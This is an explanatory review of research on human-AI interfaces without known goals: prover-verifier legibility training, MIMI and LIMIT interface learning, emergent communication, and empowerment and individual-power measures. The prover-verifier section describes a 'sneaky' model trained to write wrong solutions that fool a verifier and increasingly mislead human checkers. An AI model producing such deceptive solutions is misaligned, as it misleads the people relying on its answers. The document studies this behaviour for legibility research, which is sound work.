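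An exaggerated tilt indicator gives an accurate impression of the tilt only to the person the assistant has modelled. A pilot who reads instruments accurately would overestimate the tilt, and so would the modelled pilot if she learned to correct her own error. However, Reddy and colleagues observed that users who adapted to the assistant tended to do better, though their sessions were short. An agent could reduce the risk of overestimation by labelling the adjusted reading and keeping the original available.

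Another drawback of matching beliefs without considering goals is that the formula scores a useful fact no higher than an equally informative but useless one, which matters when the display has room for only one fact. An agent can decide which facts to leave out only if it knows something about what people use them for, even if it doesn't know this particular person's goal.

### Answers that people can check

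A language model's answer may depend on a long argument, and the reader needs to know whether to accept the answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) calls such an answer legible if people accept it when it is right and can't be fooled by a similar one that is wrong. This is a narrower aim than explaining how the model reached its answer, because a model could write a proof that anyone can check after finding the result in some other way.

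The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. They then added a second, smaller model as a stand-in for the human reader, and trained the two in alternating rounds:

1. The small model, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using examples from earlier rounds.
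2. The large model, the *prover*, receives one of two roles at random. In the *helpful* role, it earns its reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it earns it for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

Without the sneaky role, the verifier might rarely see a confident tone or a familiar layout attached to a wrong answer, so it could learn to trust them. The sneaky prover searches for such weaknesses, and the next round of training corrects them. The helpful prover can then keep a good score only by writing solutions that the verifier can recognize as correct.

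Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this game has a stable outcome in which the verifier moves first exactly when two conditions can both hold: the helpful prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no prover ever persuades the verifier to accept a wrong one. The proof assumes that provers can use any possible strategy, which real language models can't, so it can guide the design of training but doesn't guarantee the result.

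In the experiment, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds of training. The prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Over the same rounds, people who had limited time and had taken no part in the training also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which suggests that a small model can partly stand in for a human reader.

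But the same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew more subtle. The training thus produces a model that can write clearly and one that can mislead, which differ only in their assigned role. The training also needs problems with known answers, such as school mathematics, to decide which solutions to reward. Many things people ask an agent to explain, such as why it chose one plan over another, have no known answer to check against.

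Kirchner and colleagues measured how often people judged solutions correctly, which is a better test than asking whether the solutions seemed clear. Readers in a study by Steyvers and colleagues put too much trust in long explanations, and a sneaky solution similarly misleads people by seeming clear. A company that trained its model only on readers' ratings would reward both the helpful prover and the sneaky one for seeming clear.

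## Can signals gain a shared meaning without the goal being known?

People already know the conventions behind words, reaching motions and tilt indicators, but a new prosthetic hand may have none. Suppose sensors on the wearer's forearm pick up two kinds of muscle contraction, a flex and a stretch, and the hand can open or close. The wearer doesn't know which contraction does what, and the hand's controller has no information about what she wants to pick up. Designers usually choose a mapping themselves, ask the wearer for labelled examples, or have her rate the results. Someone who is completely paralysed and uses a brain implant may not be able to give examples or ratings, which leaves the controller with neither a known goal nor an agreed code.

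### A score that leaves out the goal

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) assume that people's commands become less noisy as an interface becomes more intuitive. For example, a typist presses the keys she means on a familiar keyboard, but presses wrong ones or tries several if someone has shuffled the keys. An interface might detect this difference without information about what she is trying to write.

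Let s be the state before a command, x the command and s′ the next state. The score for an interface adds two amounts of information:

score = I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

The first term measures how much the user's command depends on what she sees. The second measures how much the next state depends on her command. On the right-hand side, H(x) is the *entropy* of the commands, the uncertainty in bits about which one she will give. H(x | s, s′) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the state change from s to s′.

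Suppose the prosthetic hand is open half the time and closed the other half, and the wearer always wants to change it. Four cases then give these scores in bits:

| Case | Command depends on what she sees | Next state depends on command | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has learned what each contraction does | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She contracts at random, but each contraction has a fixed effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
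| She contracts at random, and the effects are random too | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She gives up and always flexes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case the second term is zero because what she sees already determines her command. The score drops if the hand responds erratically or the wearer gives up. But the score is the same for a wearer who has mastered the hand and one who is completely confused by it, because the noise in the confused wearer's commands raises the second term by as much as it lowers the first. The exact score penalizes noise only if the state change doesn't reveal which command she gave. So the argument that a high score means an intuitive interface fails in this simple case, and support for that claim has to come from experiments.

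The interface has no access to the probabilities needed to calculate the score exactly, so it estimates the score from recorded triples of state, command and next state. A neural network learns to tell real triples from fake ones, in which a random command from the record replaces the actual one. This is easier when commands and state changes share more information, and the network's success gives a lower bound on the score. The researchers stop the network's training after 1,000 steps to avoid keeping the user waiting. A rough estimate is good enough because the interface only has to rank mappings.

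Their method, the mutual information-maximizing interface (MIMI), starts with a random mapping from commands to actions. The user attempts her task ten times, and MIMI scores the mapping. It then chooses the next mapping based on all the scores so far, using Bayesian optimization, a search method for cases where each trial takes a lot of time or effort.

### Old recordings, a rotated mouse and a moon lander

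Reddy and colleagues first checked the score against data from four earlier projects, where they knew how well people had performed with different interfaces. The data covered 540,000 time steps and five tasks: typing by eye gaze, two tasks with a simulated robot arm, and two versions of *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft using thrusters. In four of the five tasks, higher scores were associated with better performance. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings by score and performance.

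In one version of the lander game, the correlation was at first strongly negative. An assistant had prevented crashes by overriding many of the player's commands, which weakened the link between each command and what happened immediately afterward but gave the player more influence over where the craft ended up. The correlation became positive when the researchers compared commands with the state at the end of each attempt. They could spot the problem only because they had the true results. A designer who doesn't know the user's goal has to decide in advance how far ahead to look, and a wrong choice can reverse the ranking.

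Next, 12 people used a mouse to steer a cursor from the centre of the screen to a target. The interface rotated the mouse's direction by a fixed angle, the only number MIMI had to learn. Each person tried five random angles and, in a separate phase, up to 30 angles that MIMI proposed, with ten attempts at each. In less than half an hour, MIMI found angles that let people reach the targets much faster than the random ones. The rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87. People with a badly rotated mouse sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where several commands have the same result. This lowers even the exact score, which may partly explain why it worked so well here. On a seven-point scale, participants gave MIMI 5.83 for improving over time, compared with 3.33 for the random angles. They also felt somewhat more in control (4.92 compared with 4.08), but that difference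 was not statistically significant.

In the last trial, the paper's first author played *Lunar Lander* with hand gestures in front of a webcam. An eight-parameter mapping linked the distances between the thumb and the four fingertips to two thruster controls. After 200 attempts, the player usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. By then, for example, touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster. This shows that the method can produce a usable code where no obvious one exists, but the only player was an expert who had helped invent the method.

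### Signals from the machine to the person

Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, study the opposite direction, where the machine has information that the person needs and must choose signals without an agreed code. In their example, an interface has a record of where a missing phone is and can light up two strips of LEDs, but one person might take the left strip to mean "how far across the room" and another "how far ahead".

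If θ is the hidden information, a the person's action and s the state, the ideal interface maximizes

I(a; θ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, θ).

This is high if the person's actions vary a lot overall, but are predictable for any one location of the phone. Calculating it directly would take too long, so LIMIT trains three neural networks together:

1. The first predicts the person's action from the state and the signal.
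2. The second chooses a signal based on the state and the hidden information.
3. The third tries to recover the hidden information from the predicted actions.

Training fits the signals to this person by reducing the difference between what she did and what the first network predicts she would do after the signal the second network would now choose. It also reduces the difference between the hidden information and the third network's guess, which stops different locations from leading to the same action. Training gives more weight to recent data because people change how they read the signals.

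In an online study, 37 people looked at two coloured bars and guessed where the phone was. Their guesses were closer with LIMIT's signals than with a random mapping. The researchers had trained this version of LIMIT on simulated people, and it didn't adapt during the study. But participants saw the phone's true location after each of the nine rounds, so the study measured how easily people could learn a fixed code.

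LIMIT did adapt in a second study, where 11 people used musical notes to position a robot arm, lights to find a spot in a room, and inflatable bags on a robot arm to correct its movement. The rival method searched for good signals by Bayesian optimization, as MIMI does, but it was given the true reward. People made significantly smaller errors with LIMIT only in the light task. In the other two tasks, they were about equally accurate with both methods, but faster and more direct with LIMIT. They also rated its signals as more consistent and easier to understand. The tests of speed and accuracy probably overstate how certain the differences are, because they counted each round as a separate observation even though all the rounds came from the same 11 people.

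LIMIT assumes that different information calls for different actions, which isn't always true. Christie and Losey give the example of a driver who is going straight ahead and doesn't need to react to a pedestrian on the opposite pavement. LIMIT might learn signals that make her slow down anyway.

The method also relies on the goal staying the same. Suppose the hidden information is which button on the drinks machine makes tea, and half the visitors want tea and half want coffee. With clear labels, everyone can get the right drink. But a visitor is equally likely to press the left button whichever drink it makes, so her action carries no information about which button makes tea, and the labels score zero. In the studies, everyone was always trying to reach the place the signal indicated. MIMI doesn't have this limitation, because people with varied goals give varied commands, which tends to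 raise its score.

### When the mapping is consistently wrong

Swapping the names of the outcomes leaves mutual information unchanged, so a mapping that is wrong every time can score as high as a helpful one. Christie and Losey describe an interface that shows blue when the phone is on the right and red when it is on the left, and a person who goes left for blue and right for red. The phone's position can be worked out exactly from her movements, so the score is perfect, but she always walks away from the phone. A similar problem occurred in the cursor study, where MIMI tended to settle on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which sends the cursor the opposite way from the mouse.

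According to both papers, people can still learn a consistent mapping, even a backward one. Participants in the cursor study found angles near 180 degrees easier to handle than those near 90, and one participant imagined doing the opposite of the usual movement. Schone, Udeozor and colleagues tested a harder case in *Biomimetic versus arbitrary motor control strategies for bionic hand skill learning* (2024). They trained 40 people without disabilities to use a bionic hand, for two to three hours a day over four days. Half controlled it by making the gesture they wanted it to make with their own hand. The others used unrelated gestures, such as holding up a certain number of fingers.

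On the first day, the group with matching gestures moved objects faster, but was no better at handling fragile ones. The gap in speed narrowed with training, though this group was still faster at one task on the fourth day. When everyone then had to learn a new set of gestures, those who had trained with unrelated gestures adapted better. An arbitrary code can therefore work about as well as a natural one after roughly ten hours of practice. But the experimenters had told participants what each gesture did, and someone who has to discover the code would probably need longer.

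The reply holds only for people who have the time and feedback to learn. Participants in both of LIMIT's user studies learned the right answer at the end of each round. Similarly, if the labels on a drinks machine are swapped, a regular visitor will get one wrong drink and then press the other button. That consistency doesn't help someone who uses the machine only once, and a person who misreads a fire exit signal may not get a second try.

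It can also be hard to tell whether the person has learned anything. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which users and a decoder of muscle signals adapted to each other. The data show how the pair changed together but generally don't determine how the user adapted. Better joint performance is therefore weak evidence that the user has learned the code, since the decoder may have done most of the adapting.

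### Codes that artificial agents invent

A reward for the right outcome would rule out the backward mapping. Artificial agents get such a reward in research on *emergent communication*, which studies how they develop their own codes. The basic setting is a signalling game, introduced by the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal that has no meaning yet. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both earn a reward if the action suits the state. Each agent becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to a reward, so a code develops. These agents have the goal built into their training, whereas MIMI and LIMIT work without the user's reward.

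People often can't read the resulting codes. If ten signals stand for ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them up, and all of them earn the same reward. A signal may also stand for something people wouldn't think of. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in games where a sender describes a picture, agents may signal the background colour or the brightness instead of the animal. Researchers tried to prevent this by showing the sender and receiver different pictures of the same kind of animal, but the signals matched human categories only slightly better. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) adds that messages may carry useless information and fit only the setting where the agents trained.

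The usual format of the signals also makes their meanings harder to learn. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, point out that most systems use signals that are all equally different from one another, like a row of unmarked buttons. Learning what nine of them mean helps with the tenth only by elimination. In their alternative, each signal is a point in space, and training can move signals with similar meanings closer together. The agents played a picture game with ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Mistaking one animal for another still earned most of the reward, while mistaking an animal for a vehicle earned nothing.

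They then tested whether people could understand the code. Participants saw a plot of eight signals with English labels and a ninth without a label, along with two pictures, one of an animal and one of a vehicle. They picked the right picture 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an average over five separately trained sets of agents, with about 300 answers for each. But participants only had to judge whether the unlabeled signal was closer to the animals or to the vehicles on the plot, and the researchers had already translated most of the code for them.

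Designers can also tie the code to human language from the start. The agents of Toquebiau and colleagues learn to act and to describe what they see at the same time. In one task, they hunt prey on a grid where each can see only its surroundings, and they describe the prey's position with words such as "North". The researchers wrote a program that supplies example descriptions. Training rewards an agent for producing the right description and also teaches it to match descriptions with observations, so that it can interpret messages as well as send them. These agents did better than three types of agents that developed their own codes, and they adapted better to new partners. But people can read the messages because the researchers, who knew the goal, designed the vocabulary and chose which facts to name based on the task.

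An earlier method, *ETHER* (Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023), lets agents invent a code and then aligns it with the language of their instructions, based on which words and visual features tend to occur together, but the alignment was only partial. Recent work is still trying to close the gap between invented codes and human language. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) adjusts the settings of the games to make the resulting codes more useful for training models of human language. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) looks for rules in the codes automatically, because interpreting them still takes a lot of manual work. In *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, Peters (2025) argues that the field lacks standard ways to evaluate a code and that most of its tasks are too simple to require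 anything like human language.

### Coordination without understanding

Even a pair that always earns the full reward may not share a code. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, simulated agents that take turns as sender and receiver from separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. They have nothing in common except the signal and the reward, and they don't know in advance which action suits which light. Suppose red calls for closing the switch and green for opening it, and the agents have developed these habits with two signals, "ba" and "di":

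| Agent | Red light | Green light | Hears "ba" | Hears "di" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | sends "ba" | sends "di" | opens | closes |
| Second | sends "di" | sends "ba" | closes | opens |

Every exchange between the two agents succeeds, whichever one is sending. But the first agent sends "ba" for red and responds to "ba" as if it meant green, while the second sends "ba" for green and responds to it as if it meant red. A newcomer can't respond correctly to both agents, because one sends "ba" for red and the other sends it for green.

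In 1,000 simulated runs, pairs always learned to earn the full reward, but in about half of their exchanges the sender would have responded to its own signal differently from the receiver. When a third agent joined, the average reward settled at 80% of the maximum, even after 10,000 more exchanges. When three agents all communicated with one another from the start, they almost always developed a shared code. Kondylidis and colleagues therefore suggest training a pair with a third agent and removing it later. The simulations involved no people, and total separation is an extreme case, since a person and a machine can usually both see at least some of what happens.

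In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), 69 participants each worked with an AI to sort ten shapes into up to three groups. The participant saw the shapes in grey, while the AI received only their colour values, so neither had enough information to sort them well alone. They took turns proposing the name A, B or C for a shape, which the other could accept or reject. Neither received a reward or the right answer.

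In one version, the AI compared each proposed name with the one it was already using. It accepted the new name if that name fitted its own view of the shape at least as well. If the new name fitted only a third as well, the AI accepted it one time in three. The researchers scored how closely the AI's final names matched those that a model with access to both views would choose, on a scale from 0 to 1. This AI scored 0.765, compared with 0.468 for one that rejected every proposal. An AI that accepted every proposal scored 0.717, which was not significantly different from the selective version. The benefit therefore came mainly from taking the person's names into account, and it remains unclear whether weighing them against the AI's own evidence helps. The names had no meaning at the start, but both sides already shared the task of sorting the shapes.

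## How can a person's power to reach their goals be measured?

MIMI and LIMIT can settle on a mapping that sends people the wrong way every time. A better score would reflect whether people get what they want. An agent that doesn't know what someone wants can't measure that directly, but it may be able to measure their power, meaning how well they could reach whatever goal they might have.

### Why power might stand in for a goal

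Savings, good health and knowledge are useful both to someone who wants to sail round the world and to someone who wants to raise a family. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that the same things help with nearly all long-term goals, so a safe AI system would only have to empower people and would not need a detailed model of human values. He argues that as the discount factor approaches 1, so that distant outcomes count almost as much as present ones, the plan that is best for a person's power becomes the same as the plan that is best for her values. He also expects errors in a model of human values to build up as those values change, while power stays useful whatever the new values are.

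Cannell asserts this convergence without deriving it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a related 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to seek power. This is only a tendency, so any particular person can be an exception.

Several readers of Cannell's post objected that people acquire power to spend it. A tourist who boards a deep-sea submarine and a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree both give up options on purpose. An agent that cared only about their options would try to stop both. It might also help someone save money but never want her to buy anything.

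Cannell accepts much of this. He replies that power is a good guide only to what people want in the long term, which is why his title says "almost", and that an agent could learn their short-term wishes separately. He also concedes that the convergence fails for someone who wants to die. Designers would still have to decide where the short term ends. An agent that looks only a little way ahead protects options that don't matter for long, and one that looks too far ahead hoards. The argument is therefore stronger for distant goals than for immediate ones, such as a cup of tea now.

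### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

The oldest formal measure of this kind comes from research on animals and robots. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) note that sugar gives a bacterium more places it can go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They compare this with mobility in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player. A player with more moves is better off on average.

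Counting actions isn't enough to measure control, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the world as a communication channel. A person's actions are the signal that goes in, and what she senses later is the signal that comes out. Her empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is what she senses n steps later, and the maximum is over all the probabilities with which she might choose each sequence. If nothing happens by chance, this is the logarithm of the number of results she can tell apart. A drinks machine with one working button for tea and another for coffee gives her one bit. If each button delivers the other drink one time in ten, her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

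The maximum is taken over all ways of acting, including ones that nobody would use. Someone who wants tea would not choose a button by tossing a coin, but the machine reaches its full one bit only when each button is pressed half the time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that the measure considers only how an agent could affect the world, and that an agent seeking empowerment would not itself act according to the maximizing probabilities. For the same reason, empowerment doesn't depend on what the person knows. The machine scores one bit whether its labels are correct, missing or swapped.

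Designers also have to decide which results count. If a reader turns a page with her left hand instead of her right, the book ends up the same, but she can feel the difference. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the actor can perceive. Their later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), describes the measure as capturing the options that are both available and visible to an organism. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state that an agent wants to control. A button that changes the colour of a light adds nothing to the measure if the sensor registers only the drink, but it adds as much as a second drink would if the sensor registers the whole state.

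Empowerment can therefore include influence that nobody wants. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal in total darkness that can produce a flash and see it. This ability raises the animal's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A simple calculation of channel capacity therefore includes control of that money in your empowerment, even though you have no way to work out the sequence. He suggests counting only the outputs that a person could realistically compute.

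A reader of his post took the problem further and imagined an agent that forces someone to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts everything she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her empowerment is enormous because her actions determine that fate, but she has no way to bring about a future she would like.

### Capability: could she reach this goal if she tried?

Heitzig and Potham take their starting point from the capability approach to welfare, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, and build their measure from possible goals. For each goal g on a list, they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if she pursued it. Her goal-attainment capability C(s, g) in state s follows three rules:

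- If the goal already holds in s, C = 1.
- If everything has ended and the goal does not hold, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)], where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The average E in the last rule depends on the agent's policy and on the human model for someone with goal g. The result is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted by a factor of γ for each step taken to reach it.

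The visitor with β = 2 presses the right button on the labelled drinks machine 88% of the time. If γ = 0.9 and the drink arrives one step later, her capability for tea is 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79. If she can pour a wrong drink away and try once more, it rises to 0.9 × (0.88 + 0.12 × 0.79) = 0.88.

Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from axioms. They require that capability depend only on how probable each course of events is, that it be zero exactly when the person can't reach the goal, and that it be below 1 until she has reached it. Other axioms make the capability in one state depend in a regular way on those in the possible next states. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

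### Individual power: adding up the goals

To combine the capabilities into one number, Heitzig and Potham state seven more axioms:

- Only the list of capability values matters, and not which goal has which value.
- Power rises continuously with each capability.
- If a goal is equally attainable in two states, it doesn't affect which of them gives more power.
- Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.
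- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change which state ranks higher.
- The powers from two unconnected situations add up.

They prove that, apart from the choice of unit, only one family of formulas satisfies all seven:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The axioms on labels, increases, independence and unreachable goals produce a sum with one term per goal. Invariance to a shared delay turns each term into a power of the capability, and additivity supplies the logarithm. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. If she can choose between tea and coffee and can also switch a lamp on or off, she has four combined goals and two bits, one from each choice.

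The axiom that favours reliability requires the exponent ζ (zeta) to exceed 1. Suppose there are four possible drinks. One machine lets the visitor choose between two of them and always delivers her choice. Another has two buttons that each toss a coin, so that one delivers tea or coffee and the other delivers cocoa or soup. The reliable machine gives capabilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0, while the coin-tossing machine gives 0.5 for every drink. With ζ = 1, both sets add up to 2, so both machines score one bit. With ζ = 2, the reliable machine still scores one bit, but the other scores zero because its squared capabilities add up to 1. Heitzig and Potham think that a person who chooses between two certain outcomes is clearly more powerful than one who chooses between two coin tosses.

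They suggest ζ = 2, partly for reasons of symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance alone decides and each outcome is equally likely, the formula gives (1 − ζ) · log₂ k, which is exactly the opposite number when ζ = 2. They read the two cases as one where the person has all the power and one where nature has it. (Scores below zero are possible here because these examples leave out goals that already hold. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps individual power at zero or above.)

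This symmetry is attractive, but it can't justify the consequences of the choice of ζ. For example, one machine might make coffee whatever anyone presses, while a panel gives both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers the right drink 60% of the time. With ζ = 2, the machine scores 0 bits and the panel scores −0.47. With ζ just above 1, the machine still scores 0 but the panel scores about 0.26. A high ζ can therefore favour certainty for some people over a moderate chance for everyone, and the preference for reliability is a value judgement as well as a mathematical condition.

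The measure also depends on how the goals are listed. If the list contains tea and nine kinds of coffee, and the visitor is certain to get whichever she chooses, she has 3.32 bits of power. If tea becomes unavailable, her power falls by only 0.15 bits, even if tea is the only drink she wants. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting some goals more finely than others can distort the measure, and that someone could manipulate it this way. In an appendix, they consider treating every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The result then depends on how finely the world model divides the world into states.

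### How much events reveal about a goal

Empowerment leaves goals out, while individual power considers each goal in turn. To compare the two, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduced a quantity that lies between them, which they call *goal revelation*. It is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the course of events ξ (xi) that follows from the present state:

revelation = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ).

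H(G) is an observer's initial uncertainty about the goal, and H(G | ξ) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer sees what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues usually assume the observer starts out thinking all N goals are equally likely, so revelation can't exceed log₂ N. This starting belief is the observer's, and the agent that calculates individual power still has no belief about which goal the person holds.

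Revelation for the visitor with β = 2 is 0.47 bits on the labelled panel and zero on the unlabelled one.

Revelation can fall short of its maximum for two reasons. People with different goals may act the same way, like the visitor who wants a drink and the one who just enjoys pressing the button. Different behaviour can also lead to the same events, for example when a faulty machine ignores half the presses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the remaining uncertainty about the goal is exactly the sum of these two effects. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, events can reveal at most one bit about the goal, no matter how well the person acts or how long anyone watches.

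### The chain of bounds

The main result of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is a chain of inequalities:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

*Directed information* measures, step by step, how much an observer can learn about the next state from the person's actions so far, beyond what the earlier states already show. All four quantities are in bits.

**From power to revelation.** Imagine an observer who watches what happens and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came true. If people usually get what they want, this guess is usually right. An observer who can usually guess the goal can't be very uncertain about it, and a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a number. If I is individual power, the observer's error rate is at most e = 1 − 2^I / N, and revelation is at least

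B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e). If e is no better than the error rate of random guessing, B is zero. From there, the floor rises with individual power, and it reaches log₂ N when people can be sure of attaining every goal.

This step requires that no course of events satisf1es two goals at once, since otherwise the observer would not know which one to guess. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can often meet this requirement by counting only the first goal that comes true. They also allow ζ = 1, which Heitzig and Potham's axioms exclude. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, the floor for the labelled panel is 0.47 bits, which is all the information the events provide. With ζ = 2, the floor drops to 0.23 bits, so a stronger preference for reliability weakens the guarantee.

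**From revelation to directed information.** A person's goal affects the world only through her actions, so events can't reveal more information about her goal than her actions supply. On the labelled panel, the visitor's press determines which drink she gets, so her actions supply one bit. Only 0.47 bits of that are about her goal, and the rest comes from her slips. If she never slipped, the two quantities would be equal.

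Ordinary mutual information would not work in the proof, because people react to what they see. Suppose a lamp lights up red or green at random, and someone who was hoping for one of the colours presses a button only if it appears. The colour alone reveals nothing about which one she hoped for, but the colour and whether she pressed the button together reveal it completely. Her action carries information about the lamp even though it didn't affect the lamp. Directed information avoids this problem by counting only the information that actions carry about later states.

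**From directed information to empowerment.** Empowerment is the most information a person could send into the world through any way of acting. Her actual way of acting is one of these, so she can't send more information than her empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that lets her react to events as they happen and counts every step, not just the final state, so it is never lower than the original version.

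The chain implies that if people can reliably reach their goals, events must reveal a lot about those goals, and people's actions must have a lot of influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove with examples that the reverse doesn't always hold: actions can have a lot of influence without events revealing any goal, and events can reveal a lot about people's goals without anyone reaching them.

### The toggle board

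A person in a hall wants to enter one of the four rooms leading off it. A board on the wall has seven switches that don't control anything. She has three steps. An agent that doesn't know which room she wants can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or lock the doors and free the switches.

If the switches work, at each step she can flip any one of the seven or do nothing. Eight options at each of three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, which is 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, she can enter one of four rooms at one of the three steps, or stay in the hall, so there are only 13 possibilities.

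| What the agent enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An agent that maximized empowerment would free the switches and lock her out of every room. The gap in empowerment between this option and unlocking the doors grows without limit as the board gets more switches or she gets more steps. With the doors locked, she would keep trying a door, but nothing would happen whichever room she wanted, so an observer would learn nothing about her goal. She could signal which room she wants with the switches, but this would reveal at most 2 bits and would not open the door. Individual power ranks the two options in the opposite order, because she has 2 bits with the doors unlocked, while with them locked her capabilities sum to zero and the logarithm falls to minus infinity.

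The example is artificial, but most of what real people could change about the world doesn't matter to them. They care whether a room is clean, for instance, but not where each speck of dust lies. A designer could make empowerment work in this example by using a sensor that registers only which room the person is in. But the designer would then be deciding in advance what people care about, as they would by listing possible goals.

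### The swapped interface

No choice of sensor would solve the other problem. Suppose there are two possible goals, and an interface delivers the one the person is pursuing 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both. Events then reveal 0.9 bits about the goal, because a success identifies it and a failure gives no information.

Suppose someone rewires the interface to swap the outcomes of the two goals, but the person keeps acting as before. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out her goal from the outcome 90% of the time, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what she wants, so the floor calculated from individual power (with ζ = 1) falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

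Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of goals, as long as pursuing one goal never brings about another before the rewiring. No measure that stays the same when goals swap names can guarantee that people reach any of them. The drinks machine shows how each measure responds to its labels, for a visitor with β = 2 and no discounting:

| Labels | Right drink | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
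|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so she presses at random | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| Correct | 88% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Swapped | 12% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | −5.14 bits |

The labels don't affect empowerment. Revelation reflects the labels' effect on her choice, but not that they mislead her. Only individual power ranks the three panels as a visitor would.

The result depends on her continuing to believe the labels. If the human model had her learn from the first wrong cup, she would regain most of her power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that individual power penalizes a swapped interface without relying on MIMI's assumption about noisy commands. But unlike MIMI, it needs a model of what people with each goal would do.

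### Do the measures agree in ordinary cases?

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 states, in 1,000 groups of 50, to test the measures on examples that weren't designed to separate them. In each state, a person chooses one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Any of the outcomes could be her goal. She knows the probabilities and picks the action most likely to achieve it.

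All the inequalities held in every state, as the proof requires. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits across the states. Of this, 0.50 bits became goal revelation, and the floor guaranteed 0.27 bits of that revelation. Chance was the main reason revelation stayed so far below its maximum of 2.32 bits. In a third of the states, at least two goals also shared a best action, so even a perfect observer could not have told them apart.

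Individual power averaged 1.23 bits, more than empowerment. This is consistent with the chain because its bottom link is the floor calculated from individual power, not individual power itself. Heitzig and Potham had already proved that individual power with ζ = 1 is never below empowerment for a fully rational person who makes a single choice and for whom each outcome is one goal. For people who make mistakes, it can be lower, as on the unlabelled panel, where individual power with ζ = 1 is 0 bits and empowerment is 1 bit.

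Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then checked how often the measures ranked the same state highest in each group of 50. Empowerment and goal revelation shared a top state in 57.8% of the groups. Goal revelation and the floor, which here ranks states in the same order as individual power, shared one in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a top state only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison with a coin toss understates the agreement. Near misses were also common. The state with the highest floor had, on average, more revelation than about 96% of its group. Across a whole group, the rank correlation was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor.

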